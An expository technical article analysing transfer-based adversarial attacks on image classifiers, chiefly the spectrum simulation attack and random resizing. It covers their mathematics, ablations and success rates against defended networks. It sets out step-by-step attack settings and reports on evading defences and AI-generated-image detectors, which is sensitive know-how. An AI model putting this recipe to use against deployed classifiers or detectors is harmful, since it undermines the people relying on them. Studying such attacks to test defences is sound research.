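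The next table shows Jiang and Chen's measurements on real networks. The high-frequency share is the part of the gradient's log-scale Fourier spectrum above half the maximum frequency. The variance column divides the variance of the average of 20 resized gradients by that of a single ordinary gradient, so a value below 1 means the average is less noisy. Displacement is the distance between the averaged and original gradients, divided by the original's length.

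| Surrogate | High-frequency share | Signal to noise, ρ | Variance after averaging | Displacement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, standard | 0.55 | 1.0 | 0.06 | 0.93 |
| ViT, standard | 0.37 | 10.1 | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training at 4 | 0.31 | 37.3 | 1.38 | 0.92 |
| ViT, adversarial training at 8 | 0.17 | 6,502 | 134.5 | 0.59 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training at 8 | – | 0.4 | 0.03 | 0.95 |

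Averaging reduced the variance on all six standard networks in the study and increased it on eight of the nine adversarially trained ones. The exception, in the last row, has a gradient as noisy as a standard network's. By this account, resizing should help the attack on that network, but it lowered the attack's success rate by 6.6 points.

With c and b estimated from real gradients, the formula predicted that resizing would hurt all seven of a new group of surrogates, but it was right about only two. Jiang and Chen therefore present the mechanism as a possible explanation rather than an established one.

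Resizing also acts as a low-pass filter, but the role of frequency is unclear. Gentler interpolation cut the loss on the adversarially trained surrogate from 10.4 to 5.1 points, which suggests that the filtering matters. But a low-pass filter should hardly change a gradient that is already smooth, and the measured displacements are around 90% of the gradient's length on most networks. When Jiang and Chen modelled resizing as a fixed linear filter on the gradient, the error was larger than the gradient. Much of the displacement probably arises because the network responds differently to the resized picture, which a filter on the original gradient cannot capture.

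### Results for other attacks, including spectrum simulation

Jiang and Chen added resizing to ten published attacks and tested them against Swin. Resizing lowered all ten success rates with the adversarially trained surrogate and raised nine with the standard one. Most of these changes were too small to distinguish from chance, and the ten attacks share so much that they amount to only four or five independent tests.

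The spectrum simulation attack (SSA), which randomly rescales the image's frequencies, lost far more than any other attack on the adversarially trained surrogate. Its success rate fell from 41.8% to 26.2%, while Admix lost 3.2 points and momentum 1.7. SSA was also the only attack that did not gain on the standard surrogate, where its success rate went from 22.9% to 22.3%. In a separate test with more copies per step, however, resizing raised SSA's success rate by 7.8 points on the standard surrogate and lowered it by 6.6 on the adversarially trained one.

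Jiang and Chen found that SSA made the surrogate's gradients less steady, the opposite of the prediction they had recorded before measuring. On a scale where 1 means repeated gradient estimates agree perfectly, SSA lowered the adversarially trained network's value from 0.97 to between 0.13 and 0.42, depending on how strongly it rescaled the frequencies. Steadier gradients would have explained why resizing did so much harm, but Jiang and Chen leave the interaction between SSA and resizing unexplained.

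### What this means for testing defences

A tester who uses an adversarially trained surrogate and leaves DIM on may run a weaker attack than necessary and overestimate the victim's robustness. TIM carries the same risk. In one test on such a surrogate, its gradient blurring lowered the attack's success rate from 67.6% to 49.2%.

The evidence for this warning comes mostly from undefended victims. When Jiang and Chen attacked a defended CIFAR-10 network from an adversarially trained surrogate, resizing raised success by 0.1 points, whereas it lowered success by 6.8 points against an undefended network. On CIFAR-100, where all the victims were adversarially trained, resizing changed success by less than 1.5 points in either direction. None of the victims used a randomised defence. DIM's transformations match those of the random resizing and padding defence, which might outweigh the harm to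 the gradient.

Jiang and Chen suggest turning resizing off when the surrogate's gradient barely changes under slight noise. A threshold fixed in advance was right for seven new ImageNet surrogates but for only three of seven on CIFAR-100. Over 27 cases it was right 21 times, just as often as checking whether the surrogate was adversarially trained.

Testers can avoid the choice by running the attack with and without resizing on both kinds of surrogate, and counting a picture as robust only if all four versions fail. This takes four times as much computation, but a transfer attack needs only about ten steps per picture, and the result can only move closer to the victim's true robustness.

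## How the spectrum simulation attack works

The spectrum simulation attack (SSA) changes how strong each frequency in a picture is but leaves the contents in place, unlike random resizing and shifting. Long and colleagues reasoned that most networks rely on similar parts of a picture, because the main object is in the same place for all of them, but on different frequencies. Varying the frequencies should therefore imitate a wider range of networks than moving the contents does.

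The claim about position holds better for undefended networks than for defended ones. Dong and colleagues found in 2019 that defended networks rely on different regions of the image.

### Spectrum saliency maps

To compare networks by frequency, Long and colleagues define the spectrum saliency map, the gradient of a network's loss with respect to the DCT coefficients of the picture:

S = ∂J(x, y) / ∂D(x)

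Each entry in a map gives how fast the loss rises as one coefficient grows. Long and colleagues averaged the maps over their test pictures separately for four networks: Inception-v3, Inception-v4, ResNet-152 and the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2. The four averaged maps look clearly different, and the researchers treat each as a kind of fingerprint of its network.

Jiang and Chen later measured the high-frequency share of the gradient's spectrum in eight networks with standard training. It ranged from 0.37 for ViT to 0.57 for ConvNeXt, with Inception-v3 at 0.39 and DenseNet-121 at 0.42. This share is only a crude summary of the spectrum, since ResNet-50 and Swin both have 0.55 despite their very different designs.

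Because the DCT is orthogonal, the chain rule reduces the map to

S = A g Aᵀ

where g is the ordinary gradient with respect to the pixels. The spectrum saliency map is simply the DCT of the pixel gradient, and it contains the same information. For any one picture, the total squared difference between two networks' maps equals the total squared difference between their pixel gradients. The frequency view is more useful when averaging over many pictures. A coefficient stands for the same wave in all of them, whereas one pixel may belong to a dog in one picture and to the sky in the next.

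An attack gains nothing just by computing its gradient in the frequency domain. *Leveraging Information Consistency in Frequency and Spatial Domain for Adversarial Attacks* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a white-box attack that compares the pixel gradient with one computed by differentiating with respect to the DCT coefficients and transforming the result back to pixels. With an orthogonal DCT, the second gradient is Aᵀ(A g Aᵀ)A = g, the same as the first. The two can then differ only through rounding, or because other parts of the attack treat them differently. The results are consistent with this. At a budget of 1 and with five steps, the comparison raised average success by 0.2 points for I-FGSM, but by 5.7 points for the diverse inputs method (DIM), which is random, and by 18.9 points for the translation-invariant method (TIM), which blurs the gradient.

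In *Supplementary Material for “Frequency Domain Model Augmentation for Adversarial Attack”*, Long, Zhang and colleagues mirrored a picture from left to right and found that the pixel gradient changed a lot while the spectrum saliency map hardly changed. They use this as another argument for the frequency view, concluding that comparing networks by pixel is unreliable. But the map's stability comes largely from the symmetry of cosine waves. Mirroring leaves some of the horizontal waves as they are and reverses the rest, so the coefficients keep their sizes and only some signs change. In the two-by-two patch from the earlier DCT example, mirroring turns the coefficient −20 into 20 and leaves the other three alone. The test is therefore little evidence that the map is a good way to distinguish networks.

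### The spectrum transformation

SSA changes the spectrum of each copy with a random transformation T:

T(x) = IDCT( D(x + ξ) ⊙ M )

IDCT is the inverse DCT, and ⊙ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. The noise ξ adds an independent Gaussian value to every pixel, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ = 16. M contains one random factor for each coefficient, drawn uniformly from 1 − ρ to 1 + ρ. With the default ρ = 0.5, each wave ends up with between 0.5 and 1.5 times its original strength. Long and colleagues also tried the DCT on small blocks, as in JPEG, but the attack transferred best with the DCT of the whole picture.

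The two-by-two patch shows the effect of M without noise. Its pixels are 100 and 120 in the top row and 80 and 100 in the bottom row.

| Pattern | Coefficient | Random factor | New coefficient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform brightness | 200 | 1.2 | 240 |
| Left minus right | −20 | 0.6 | −12 |
| Top minus bottom | 20 | 1.4 | 28 |
| Checkerboard | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

The inverse DCT gives (240 − 12 + 28 + 0)/2 = 128 for the top-left pixel. The patch becomes 128 and 140 in the top row and 100 and 112 in the bottom row. Its average brightness has risen from 100 to 120, the left-right difference has shrunk from 20 to 12, and the top-bottom difference has grown from 20 to 28. The patch is still brighter at the top and towards the right because every factor is positive and so cannot reverse a pattern.

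The checkerboard coefficient stays at 0 whatever its factor, since multiplication cannot create a frequency that the picture lacks. Adding the noise ξ can create one, because an orthogonal transform spreads Gaussian noise evenly across all coefficients. Each coefficient, including those at 0, gains an independent random value with a standard deviation of 16.

On a real photograph, the random factors mostly change colour and brightness. In an n × n colour channel, the coefficient for uniform brightness equals n times the average pixel value. A 299 × 299 channel with an average of 120 therefore has a coefficient of about 36,000, much larger than a typical coefficient for fine detail. A factor between 0.5 and 1.5 moves the channel's average to anywhere from 60 to 180. Red, green and blue receive separate factors, so one may brighten while another darkens, which tints the whole picture. The next-largest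 coefficients usually belong to broad waves, and scaling them adds gentle shading across the picture.

The expected squared change that M makes to each coefficient is proportional to the square of that coefficient. If the pixel values in such a channel have a standard deviation of 60, a uniform shift in brightness therefore accounts for 120² / (120² + 60²) = 80% of the total expected squared change. Edges consist of many waves, each multiplied by an independent factor, so they stay in place and lose little sharpness, while the errors spread over the picture as a faint texture. Long and colleagues write that the transformation "just modifies colors" and leaves the content intact.

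The scale-invariant method (SIM) is closely related to SSA. SIM darkens the image, and halving every pixel value multiplies every DCT coefficient by 0.5, which is equivalent to using an M whose entries are all 0.5. SSA draws each entry of M independently, so it also changes the relative strengths of the frequencies.

### The attack step by step

With its default settings, SSA turns a picture x into an adversarial image as follows:

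1. Start from x₀ = x.
2. Make N = 20 copies of the current image xₜ, each with new random values for ξ and M.
3. Compute the surrogate's loss on each copy, using the true label, and follow the gradient back through the transformation to the pixels of xₜ.
4. Average the 20 gradients and move every pixel by 1.6 in the direction of the average's sign.
5. Clip every pixel to within 16 of its original value and to the valid range from 0 to 255.
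6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until there have been ten steps.

As a formula, each step is

xₜ₊₁ = Clip( xₜ + α · sign( (1/N) · Σ ∇J(T(xₜ), y) ) )

with a fresh T in each term of the sum. Long and colleagues call this basic version S²I-FGSM. It combines easily with momentum, DIM or TIM, since it changes only how the attacker estimates the gradient. The copies are temporary. They may differ from the original by far more than the budget of 16, but the final image contains only the accumulated steps, which stay within it.

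Each adversarial image requires 200 gradient computations, compared with 10 for momentum or DIM and 150 for Admix. Long and colleagues needed 1.9 to 3.8 seconds per image on an RTX 3090 graphics card, depending on the surrogate. The DCT and its inverse took about 0.6 seconds for every surrogate, or 15% to 32% of the total.

They chose σ and ρ near the values with the highest success rates, and stopped at 20 copies because adding more improved results only slowly. They tuned these settings with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and tested them on the same victim networks used in their main results, whereas a real transfer attacker gets no feedback from the victim.

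### The gradient through the transformation

Let g be the loss gradient at the transformed copy T(x). The attacker needs the gradient with respect to x, and the chain rule gives it by going through the transformation backwards. The gradient with respect to the rescaled coefficients is A g Aᵀ. Before the rescaling, each coefficient affected the copy through its factor in M, so its gradient picks up the same factor. Returning to pixels gives

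∇J(T(x), y) = Aᵀ( M ⊙ (A g Aᵀ) )A

The attack thus rescales the gradient's frequencies by the same factors as it does the picture's. The noise changes the point at which the network computes g, so it affects the result even though it does not appear in the formula.

In the patch example, suppose the loss depends only on the top-left pixel of the transformed patch, with a gradient of 4 there and 0 elsewhere. All four DCT coefficients of this gradient are 2. Multiplying them by the factors from before gives 2.4, 1.2, 2.8 and 1.8, and the inverse DCT turns these into 4.1 and 1.1 in the top row and −0.5 and 0.1 in the bottom row. The gradient has spread from one pixel to its neighbours, and a different M would spread it differently.

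However, the spreading has little effect on the average gradient. Each factor averages 1, so if g were the same for every copy, the mean gradient would again be g. Even a single rescaled gradient would have a cosine of about 0.96 with g, and the average over 20 copies would have one of about 0.998. Any benefit from M must therefore come from how g varies between copies.

Jiang and Chen measured a drop in agreement between gradient estimates under SSA, from 0.97 to between 0.13 and 0.42. If g had stayed constant, random factors from 0.5 to 1.5 would have lowered the agreement only to about 0.92, and factors from 0 to 2 only to 0.75. So g varies a lot, which means the network must have responded quite differently to different copies.

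The same measurements only partly support Long and colleagues' claim that transformations of the pixels, such as SIM and Admix, produce imitation models that are too similar. Admix did have steadier gradients than SSA, at 0.58. But BSR and SIA, two later attacks that transform separate blocks of the picture, reached 0.28 and 0.27, within SSA's range, so working with frequencies is evidently not the only way to obtain varied gradients.

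### Which frequencies vary most

A short calculation, which Long and colleagues do not give, shows where in the spectrum the attack varies the picture. Leave out the noise for now, and let cₖ be the k-th DCT coefficient. Rescaling changes it by rₖcₖ, where rₖ is uniform between −ρ and ρ, with a mean of 0 and a variance of ρ²/3. Expanding the loss to second order and averaging over the random factors removes the first-order terms, because each rₖ averages 0. It also removes the terms that mix two coefficients, because the factors are independent. What remains is

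E[ J(T(x), y) ] ≈ J(x, y) + (ρ²/6) · Σ cₖ² Hₖₖ

Here Hₖₖ is the curvature of the loss along coefficient k, or how quickly the loss's slope changes as that coefficient changes. In the patch, the squared coefficients are 40,000, 400, 400 and 0, so curvature along uniform brightness has 100 times the weight of curvature along either of the next two patterns. In photographs, the largest coefficients mostly belong to low frequencies, so rescaling mainly tests the perturbation against changes in the broad layout of light and colour.

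The noise adds a term that treats all frequencies alike:

(σ²/2) · (1 + ρ²/3) · Σ Hₖₖ

The table compares the two sources of variation at the default settings. It gives the standard deviation of the change to a coefficient of a given size.

| Size of the coefficient | Change from rescaling | Change from noise | Both together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| 20 | 5.8 | 16.7 | 17.6 |
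| 58 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| 1,000 | 289 | 16.7 | 289 |
| 36,000 | 10,392 | 16.7 | 10,392 |

Rescaling changes a coefficient more than the noise does only if the coefficient is larger than about 58. Most of a photograph's contrast is in a small share of the coefficients, so SSA mainly adds noise to most of the spectrum, including nearly all the fine detail.

The second-order formula also links SSA to research on flat maxima. At a sharp peak of the loss, the curvature is strongly negative, so the extra term lowers the average. An attack that maximises the average therefore favours images whose loss stays high when the large coefficients change. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023) found in experiments that perturbations from flatter regions transfer better, but had no theory of why. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial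 Transferability* (2025) gives a bound on the victim's error that involves flatness. It adds that flatness is not enough unless the surrogates are also close to the victim.

The formula is only a rough guide, because a second-order expansion is accurate only for small changes and a typical random factor shifts a channel's average brightness by 35 levels. The standard deviations in the table do not depend on the expansion.

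An experiment by Long and colleagues helps to test whether it matters which frequencies vary. They removed the DCT and its inverse, so that the noise and random factors acted directly on the pixels. The expected total squared change to the picture is the same in both versions, since the DCT preserves sums of squares. But random factors on the pixels create speckle, which spreads almost equally over all frequencies, whereas factors on the spectrum change each frequency in proportion to its strength in the picture. The frequency version transferred better from all four surrogates. This fits the idea that varying the low frequencies helps, although the pixel version may also have done worse because its strong speckle made the pictures harder for the surrogate to classify.

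However, *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (2024) tested a variant of SSA that changes only a high-frequency region covering 20% of the spectrum, and concluded that high-frequency transformations are more effective. The formula multiplies the squared coefficient by the curvature, so the size of the coefficients alone cannot determine which frequencies contribute more. The two findings are compatible if the loss curves much more sharply along high frequencies.

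### What the proof establishes

Long and colleagues support the attack with a mathematical argument in two parts. The first is a lemma from linear algebra. If B₁ and B₂ are square matrices of the same size and B₁ is invertible, some matrix C satisfies

B₁C = B₂

A suitable matrix C could therefore turn the surrogate's saliency map into the victim's. But computing C requires the victim's map, which a transfer attacker does not have, and the inverse of the surrogate's map, which may not exist. Long and colleagues acknowledge both problems and instead multiply each entry by a random factor, which is more restrictive than multiplying by C. If the two networks' maps have opposite signs at some frequency, no factor between 0.5 and 1.5 can make them agree there.

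The second part, in the supplementary material, aims to prove that the transformation "can generate diverse spectrum saliency maps". It writes the original map as a product S = D₁D₂, where D₁ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the pixels and D₂ is the derivative of the inverse DCT. After the transformation, both derivatives may have changed, by K₁ and K₂, and the new map is

S′ = (D₁ + K₁)(D₂ + K₂) ⊙ M = (S + K′) ⊙ M

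with K′ = D₁K₂ + D₂K₁ + K₁K₂. Long and colleagues conclude that S′ is a different map and so represents a different model.

The derivation has two flaws, both easy to repair. The DCT is linear, so its derivative is the same everywhere. K₂ is therefore zero, and only the term with K₁ remains in K′. To obtain K₁, Long and colleagues apply the mean value theorem to the gradient. The theorem equates the average slope between two points with the slope at some point in between, but it only holds for functions that output a single number. The gradient has one component for every pixel value, and each component may need a different intermediate point. For example, a runner who completes a lap of a circular track without stopping has an average velocity of zero, but their velocity is never zero during the lap.

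The proof does not need the theorem, because K₁ can stand for the difference between the two gradients, whatever its size, and the equation for S′ then holds automatically.

The more serious problem is that the proof shows only that the saliency map changes. It gives no reason to think that the map moves towards the victim's, which the attack requires. The same equation would hold if the noise were strong enough to hide the picture completely, and the resulting maps would be very diverse but useless. In Long and colleagues' own tuning, more variety helped only up to a point. Success fell when ρ rose above 0.5, even though stronger rescaling varies the copies more.

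They also compare the maps by eye. In their plots, the average map over five SSA copies covers almost all the frequencies that matter to the other networks, while the maps for SIM and Admix cover fewer. This is suggestive, but two networks can be sensitive to the same frequency in opposite directions. A perturbation that strengthens a wave might raise one network's loss and lower the other's.

SSA transferred badly between detectors of AI-generated images in one study. *Vulnerabilities in AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) ran it on a ResNet-50 detector with a perturbation budget of 4. The resulting images fooled that detector 97.1% of the time but a ViT-based detector only 2.0% of the time, while plain I-FGSM fooled the ViT-based detector 12.9% of the time. Averaged over all the victims, SSA did worse than I-FGSM. The random copies were presumably no less varied here than for ordinary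 classifiers.

### How closely the surrogate must match the victim

A more informative test would measure the cosine between SSA's average gradient and the victim's gradient. Pixel gradients and saliency maps would give the same result, because they are related by an orthogonal transform, which preserves cosines. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) measured the cosine between the gradients of pairs of classifiers trained to tell handwritten eights from nines. Pairs with higher cosines also had more similar perturbations.

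Theory also relies on alignment. *TRS* (2021) derives a lower bound on the probability that a perturbation transfers:

C − k · √(1 − similarity)

where the similarity is that of the two models' loss gradients. C falls and k grows as the models become less smooth, that is, as their gradients change faster from point to point. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) describes a trade-off between the same two properties, since adversarial training makes a surrogate smoother but can make its gradients less similar to the victim's. Applying such a bound to SSA would require evidence about the victim's gradients, and the proof contains none.

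Jiang and Chen tested random resizing by measuring the cosine between the signs of the surrogate's and the victim's gradients. With an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate, resizing raised the cosine by only about 0.005 on average, but the increase was consistent across three victims. The change in cosine on the unaltered picture did not predict whether resizing would alter the attack's outcome for that picture, while the change averaged over all ten steps of the attack predicted it modestly. Alignment for SSA should therefore also be measured along the whole attack.

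### Surviving a filter or a resize

A perturbation that transfers to an undefended network may still fail if a defence transforms the picture first. For a filter that multiplies each DCT coefficient by a fixed factor Fₖ, the first-order effect of a perturbation on the victim's loss is

Σ Fₖ δₖ Sₖ

where δₖ are the DCT coefficients of the perturbation and Sₖ is the victim's saliency map at the filtered picture. A symmetric blur has this form, if it treats the picture as mirrored at its borders. For the sum to be large, the perturbation must be strong at frequencies that the filter keeps, the victim must be sensitive to those frequencies, and the signs must match. The filter determines Fₖ, and anyone with the adversarial image and the victim can measure the other two. Long and colleagues' argument does not establish any of the three conditions.

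SSA's random copies practically never look blurred, even though blurring also rescales a picture's frequencies. A blur weakens all the high frequencies together, while SSA draws each factor independently. In a 299 × 299 channel, the average factor over half of the spectrum therefore typically differs from 1 by only about 0.001. A strong blur also reduces the finest waves to almost nothing, whereas SSA never multiplies them by less than 0.5. If the attack's perturbations survive blurring, it is not because the attack used blurred copies.

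A later analysis from another field shows what a more complete argument looks like. Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize*, study perturbations that people add to their own photographs to disrupt AI image editors. The editor usually shrinks the photograph by an unknown factor s before using it. Guo and colleagues model the squared effect of the perturbation as

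∫ p(ω) · r(s|ω|)² dω, over all frequencies with |ω| ≤ 1/s

Here ω is a frequency as a fraction of the highest one the original photograph can hold, p(ω) is the perturbation's energy at that frequency, and r is the editing model's sensitivity. Shrinking the photograph's width and height by a factor of s removes all frequencies above 1/s and moves the rest higher relative to the new, coarser grid. A perturbation with equal energy at all frequencies keeps only 1/s² of its energy, or a quarter when the width and height are halved.

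They then tested the model with a perturbation computed at full size. It changed the edited picture by 0.157 on a measure of visual difference when the editor did not shrink the photograph, by 0.077 at s = 2 and by 0.044 at s = 3. They also added noise in separate frequency bands and found that the model's sensitivity depended on which output they measured. The edits responded most to the lowest frequencies, but the model's internal encoding responded most at about a fifth of the maximum frequency.

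These results do not carry over directly to classifiers. Guo and colleagues count any large disturbance of the edit as a success, but an attack on a classifier must push the picture towards a wrong label. Random resizing and padding also slightly enlarges the picture instead of shrinking it, so it does not cut off the high frequencies. It lengthens every wave by up to 10% and shifts the picture by up to 32 pixels, so the perturbation must work in a new position.

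SSA includes no such movement, since its copies keep every wave in place. In Long and colleagues' main experiments against defended models, all three versions of the attack get this movement from DIM.

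## What spectrum simulation achieved against nine defences

In 2022 Long and colleagues tested the spectrum simulation attack (SSA) on the 1,000 ImageNet-compatible images, with a perturbation budget of 16 and ten steps. They used four undefended networks as surrogates: Inception-v3, Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet-v2 and ResNet-152. They attacked these four, two smaller ResNets and nine defended models.

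### The defences and the rival attacks

Only some of the nine defended models involve randomness.

| Defended model | What it does | Random? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inc-v3ens3, Inc-v3ens4, IncRes-v2ens | Three networks from ensemble adversarial training | No |
| HGD | Removes perturbations with a denoising network (1st place in 2017) | No |
| JPEG | Compresses the picture | No |
| NIPS-r3 | Rotates, zooms and shears the picture for several adversarially trained networks (3rd place) | Unclear |
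| R&P | Resizes and pads the picture at random (2nd place) | Yes |
| RS | Randomised smoothing, a vote over 100 noisy copies | Yes |
| NRP | Adds noise, then cleans the picture with a trained purifier | Yes |

Long and colleagues list NIPS-r3's transformations but do not mention whether the defence chooses them at random. The settings for the other defences come from *Spectrum Simulation Attack*, Yuyang Long's code page for the attack. Randomised smoothing used noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about 64 pixel levels, or four times the attacker's budget. NRP ran in its "dynamic" mode, which adds the random noise, and passed the purified picture to Inc-v3ens3.

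The competing attacks included momentum, random resizing (DIM), gradient blurring (TIM), Admix, and SI-NI, which combines SIM's darkened copies with another form of momentum. They also included three newer attacks. The patch-wise attack (PI) perturbs whole patches of neighbouring pixels. Variance tuning (VT) corrects each gradient using 20 more gradients from points near the current image. The feature-importance attack (FI) disrupts the internal features that matter most to the surrogate's decision.

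### Success against undefended networks

The table gives average success rates, in per cent, for perturbations computed on Inception-v3. The averages cover only the other five networks, because nearly every attack fools the surrogate itself. Long and colleagues include the surrogate in their averages.

| Attack | Average success |
| --- | --- |
| DIM without momentum | 38.2 |
| Momentum | 45.4 |
| PI | 49.2 |
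| SSA without momentum | 56.7 |
| VT with momentum | 67.5 |
| SI-NI | 72.4 |
| FI with momentum | 78.3 |
| SSA with momentum | 83.9 |

Momentum raised SSA's success rate by 27 percentage points. Without it, SSA was weaker than several older attacks that used momentum. SSA also worked better when the target network was similar to the one used to craft the images. Using images crafted on ResNet-152, SSA with momentum fooled the two smaller ResNets about 97.5% of the time and the three Inception networks 86% to 88% of the time.

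### Success against the nine defences

Basic attacks do poorly against defended models, so Long and colleagues included DIM in every attack on those models. The next table gives the average success rate over all nine defences for attacks that also use TIM.

| Surrogate | TIM and DIM only | With VT | With Admix | With SSA | With SSA and SIM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inception-v3 | 39.0 | 54.5 | 66.1 | 74.7 | 79.3 |
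| Inception-v4 | 36.2 | 52.6 | 69.4 | 73.8 | 82.2 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 44.2 | 58.9 | 79.0 | 78.2 | 87.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 51.4 | 59.3 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 86.7 |
| All four together | 72.6 | 79.3 | 89.8 | 92.2 | 95.4 |

With Inception-v3 as the only surrogate, adding the spectrum step raised the average success rate from 39.0% to 74.7%, slightly more than TIM and DIM achieved with all four surrogates. This supports the idea behind model augmentation, that transformed copies of an image can substitute for additional surrogates.

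The advantage was smaller when the attacks used all four real surrogate models. The spectrum step then added 19.6 points instead of 35.7, and SSA's lead over Admix fell from 8.6 points to 2.4. When Inception-ResNet-v2 was the only surrogate, Admix was slightly ahead.

The average success rates hide large differences between defences, so the table below gives the rate for each one in per cent. All attacks include TIM and DIM, and those in the last column use all four surrogates.

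| Defence | TIM and DIM only | With SSA | With SSA and SIM | With SSA and SIM, four surrogates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inc-v3ens3 | 43.2 | 81.5 | 88.6 | 96.7 |
| Inc-v3ens4 | 42.1 | 81.2 | 87.8 | 96.7 |
| IncRes-v2ens | 27.9 | 69.8 | 77.9 | 95.2 |
| HGD | 36.0 | 77.8 | 81.1 | 96.3 |
| JPEG | 56.7 | 86.7 | 91.3 | 96.9 |
| NIPS-r3 | 37.4 | 77.2 | 83.3 | 96.5 |
| R&P | 30.2 | 70.1 | 77.6 | 95.7 |
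| RS | 55.8 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 92.2 |
| NRP | 22.0 | 56.0 | 55.1 | 92.2 |

The spectrum step helped least against randomised smoothing, adding 16.0 points, compared with 30.0 to 41.9 against the other defences. Combined with TIM and DIM, the patch-wise attack did better than the spectrum attack against randomised smoothing when the surrogate was Inception-v3, Inception-v4 or Inception-ResNet-v2, but not when it was ResNet-152 or all four models together. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, it fooled randomised smoothing 74.9% of the time, although it averaged only 43.7% over the nine defences. Its patch-based perturbations are probably coarser, which may help against added noise as TIM's blurring does.

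Of the nine defences, NRP was the hardest to fool from a single surrogate. With four surrogates, the spectrum step helped most against NRP, raising the attack's success rate from 43.1% to 83.5%.

### The same network with and without random resizing

The rates for R&P and IncRes-v2ens are almost identical in every column. Yuyang Long says the team ran R&P directly from the official repository of the 2017 competition entry, which is built on IncRes-v2ens. The experiments therefore tested the same network with and without randomness.

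| Attack | Surrogates | IncRes-v2ens alone | With random resizing and padding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TIM and DIM | Inception-v3 | 27.9 | 30.2 |
| SSA, TIM and DIM | Inception-v3 | 69.8 | 70.1 |
| SSA, SIM and DIM | Inception-v3 | 64.8 | 68.9 |
| SSA, SIM, TIM and DIM | Inception-v3 | 77.9 | 77.6 |
| TIM and DIM | All four | 69.3 | 73.9 |
| SSA, SIM, TIM and DIM | All four | 95.2 | 95.7 |

The complete results contain 45 such pairs, from nine attacks computed on each surrogate separately and on all four together. In 37 of them, the attack succeeded more often against the randomised version. Randomisation raised the success rate by 1.6 points on average, with effects ranging from a trivial reduction of 1.4 points to an increase of 4.8. The pairs share the same 1,000 pictures and many of the same attack components, so they are far from 45 independent tests.

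The slight disadvantage may not come from the randomness. Xie and colleagues found that IncRes-v2ens kept 99.2% of its correct answers on clean pictures with one random pattern per picture, and the competition entry's averaging should reduce this small loss. The software also differed. Long's team used a converted copy of the plain network but the original code for the randomised one. Running the original code with the random layers switched off would remove this difference.

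*Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks by Variance Tuning*, which introduced VT in 2021, reports similar results for three other attacks computed on several surrogates. They fooled IncRes-v2ens 91.0%, 83.6% and 92.3% of the time, and R&P 91.0%, 85.6% and 92.4% of the time.

In the 2017 competition, however, random resizing and padding had clearly helped this network, IncRes-v2ens. The network was public, and Xie and colleagues write in the slides presenting their entry that almost all the top attack teams used it, so they regarded the competition as close to a white-box test. Long's team, by contrast, had no defended network among its surrogates. This difference suggests, as the TIM results did, that random resizing helps mainly against an attacker who has the defended network but doesn't allow for the resizing.

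In a similar comparison, NRP did add protection. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the combination of SSA, SIM, TIM and DIM fooled Inc-v3ens3 88.6% of the time without NRP and 55.1% of the time with it. With four surrogates, the rates were 96.7% and 92.2%, so the gap shrank from 33.5 to 4.5 percentage points. NRP combines random noise with a trained purifier, and these figures do not show which of them helped. Repeating the test without the noise would separate their effects.

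### Which parts of the attack matter

Long and colleagues ran a series of ablation tests on SSA without momentum, DIM or TIM. One test compared it with the pixel version, which leaves out the DCT. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the frequency version averaged 63.9% success over the six undefended networks. This was 15.0 points higher than the pixel version, which must have averaged about 48.9%. The six include the surrogate, so if both versions fooled it almost every time, the average gap on the other five was about 18 points.

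Another test varied the DCT block size from 8 × 8 pixels up to the whole image. Larger blocks generally worked better against both undefended and defended models.

These two tests can be placed on one scale of block size, because the DCT of a single pixel is the pixel itself, so the pixel version of SSA is the block version with 1 × 1 blocks. The expected total squared change is the same at every block size, and only its distribution differs. With 8 × 8 blocks, each block brightens or darkens independently, and the copy turns into a mosaic with sharp edges between blocks. With one large block, the brightness of the whole picture shifts together and the contents stay easy to recognise.

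Small blocks may do worse only because their copies are harder to classify. To test this, one could adjust the strength of the random factors for each block size until the surrogate classifies the copies equally well at every size, then compare the attacks again.

The noise ξ and the random factors M each improved transfer, and Long and colleagues got the best results with both. Without M, the DCT and its inverse cancel out, and SSA becomes an ordinary iterative attack that averages gradients over 20 noisy copies. This version is a good baseline because it uses as many gradients as the full attack.

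In the supplement, Long and colleagues varied one setting at a time with Inception-v3 as the surrogate:

| Setting | Range tested | Effect on success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ρ, strength of the random factors | 0 to 1 | Rises from 0, peaks at 0.5, then falls |
| σ, standard deviation of the noise | 0 to 36 | Peaks at about 16 on undefended networks and is fairly high there on defended ones |
| N, number of copies | 1 to 100 | Lowest at 1, rises quickly at first and only slowly after 20 |

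The rise from ρ = 0 to ρ = 0.5 is the clearest evidence that the spectrum step itself helps, because the noise and the number of gradients stay the same. The results for N show that averaging also contributes much of SSA's strength.

Basic SSA takes between half an hour and just over an hour for all 1,000 images, depending on the surrogate. The strongest combination takes longer. If it applies all five brightness levels of SIM to each of the 20 copies, it needs 100 gradients per step on each surrogate. Scaling up the published timings would give a little under 50 seconds per image on four surrogates, which is easily practical for an attacker who prepares images in advance.

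### Other explanations for the high success rates

Every attack on the defended models includes DIM, so the rates for R&P cannot show how well SSA alone works against random resizing. Long and colleagues ran basic SSA on both R&P and IncRes-v2ens while tuning it, but published the results only as curves. DIM is probably not the only reason the randomness failed to help, since the randomness also failed against a momentum attack without DIM in the 2019 TIM experiments. Running SSA with only momentum on the same two models would show directly how well it works against random resizing without DIM.

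TIM matters less overall. Removing it from the strongest combination lowered average success from 79.3% to 73.8% with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. Success fell most against IncRes-v2ens, by 13.1 points, and rose slightly against JPEG and randomised smoothing.

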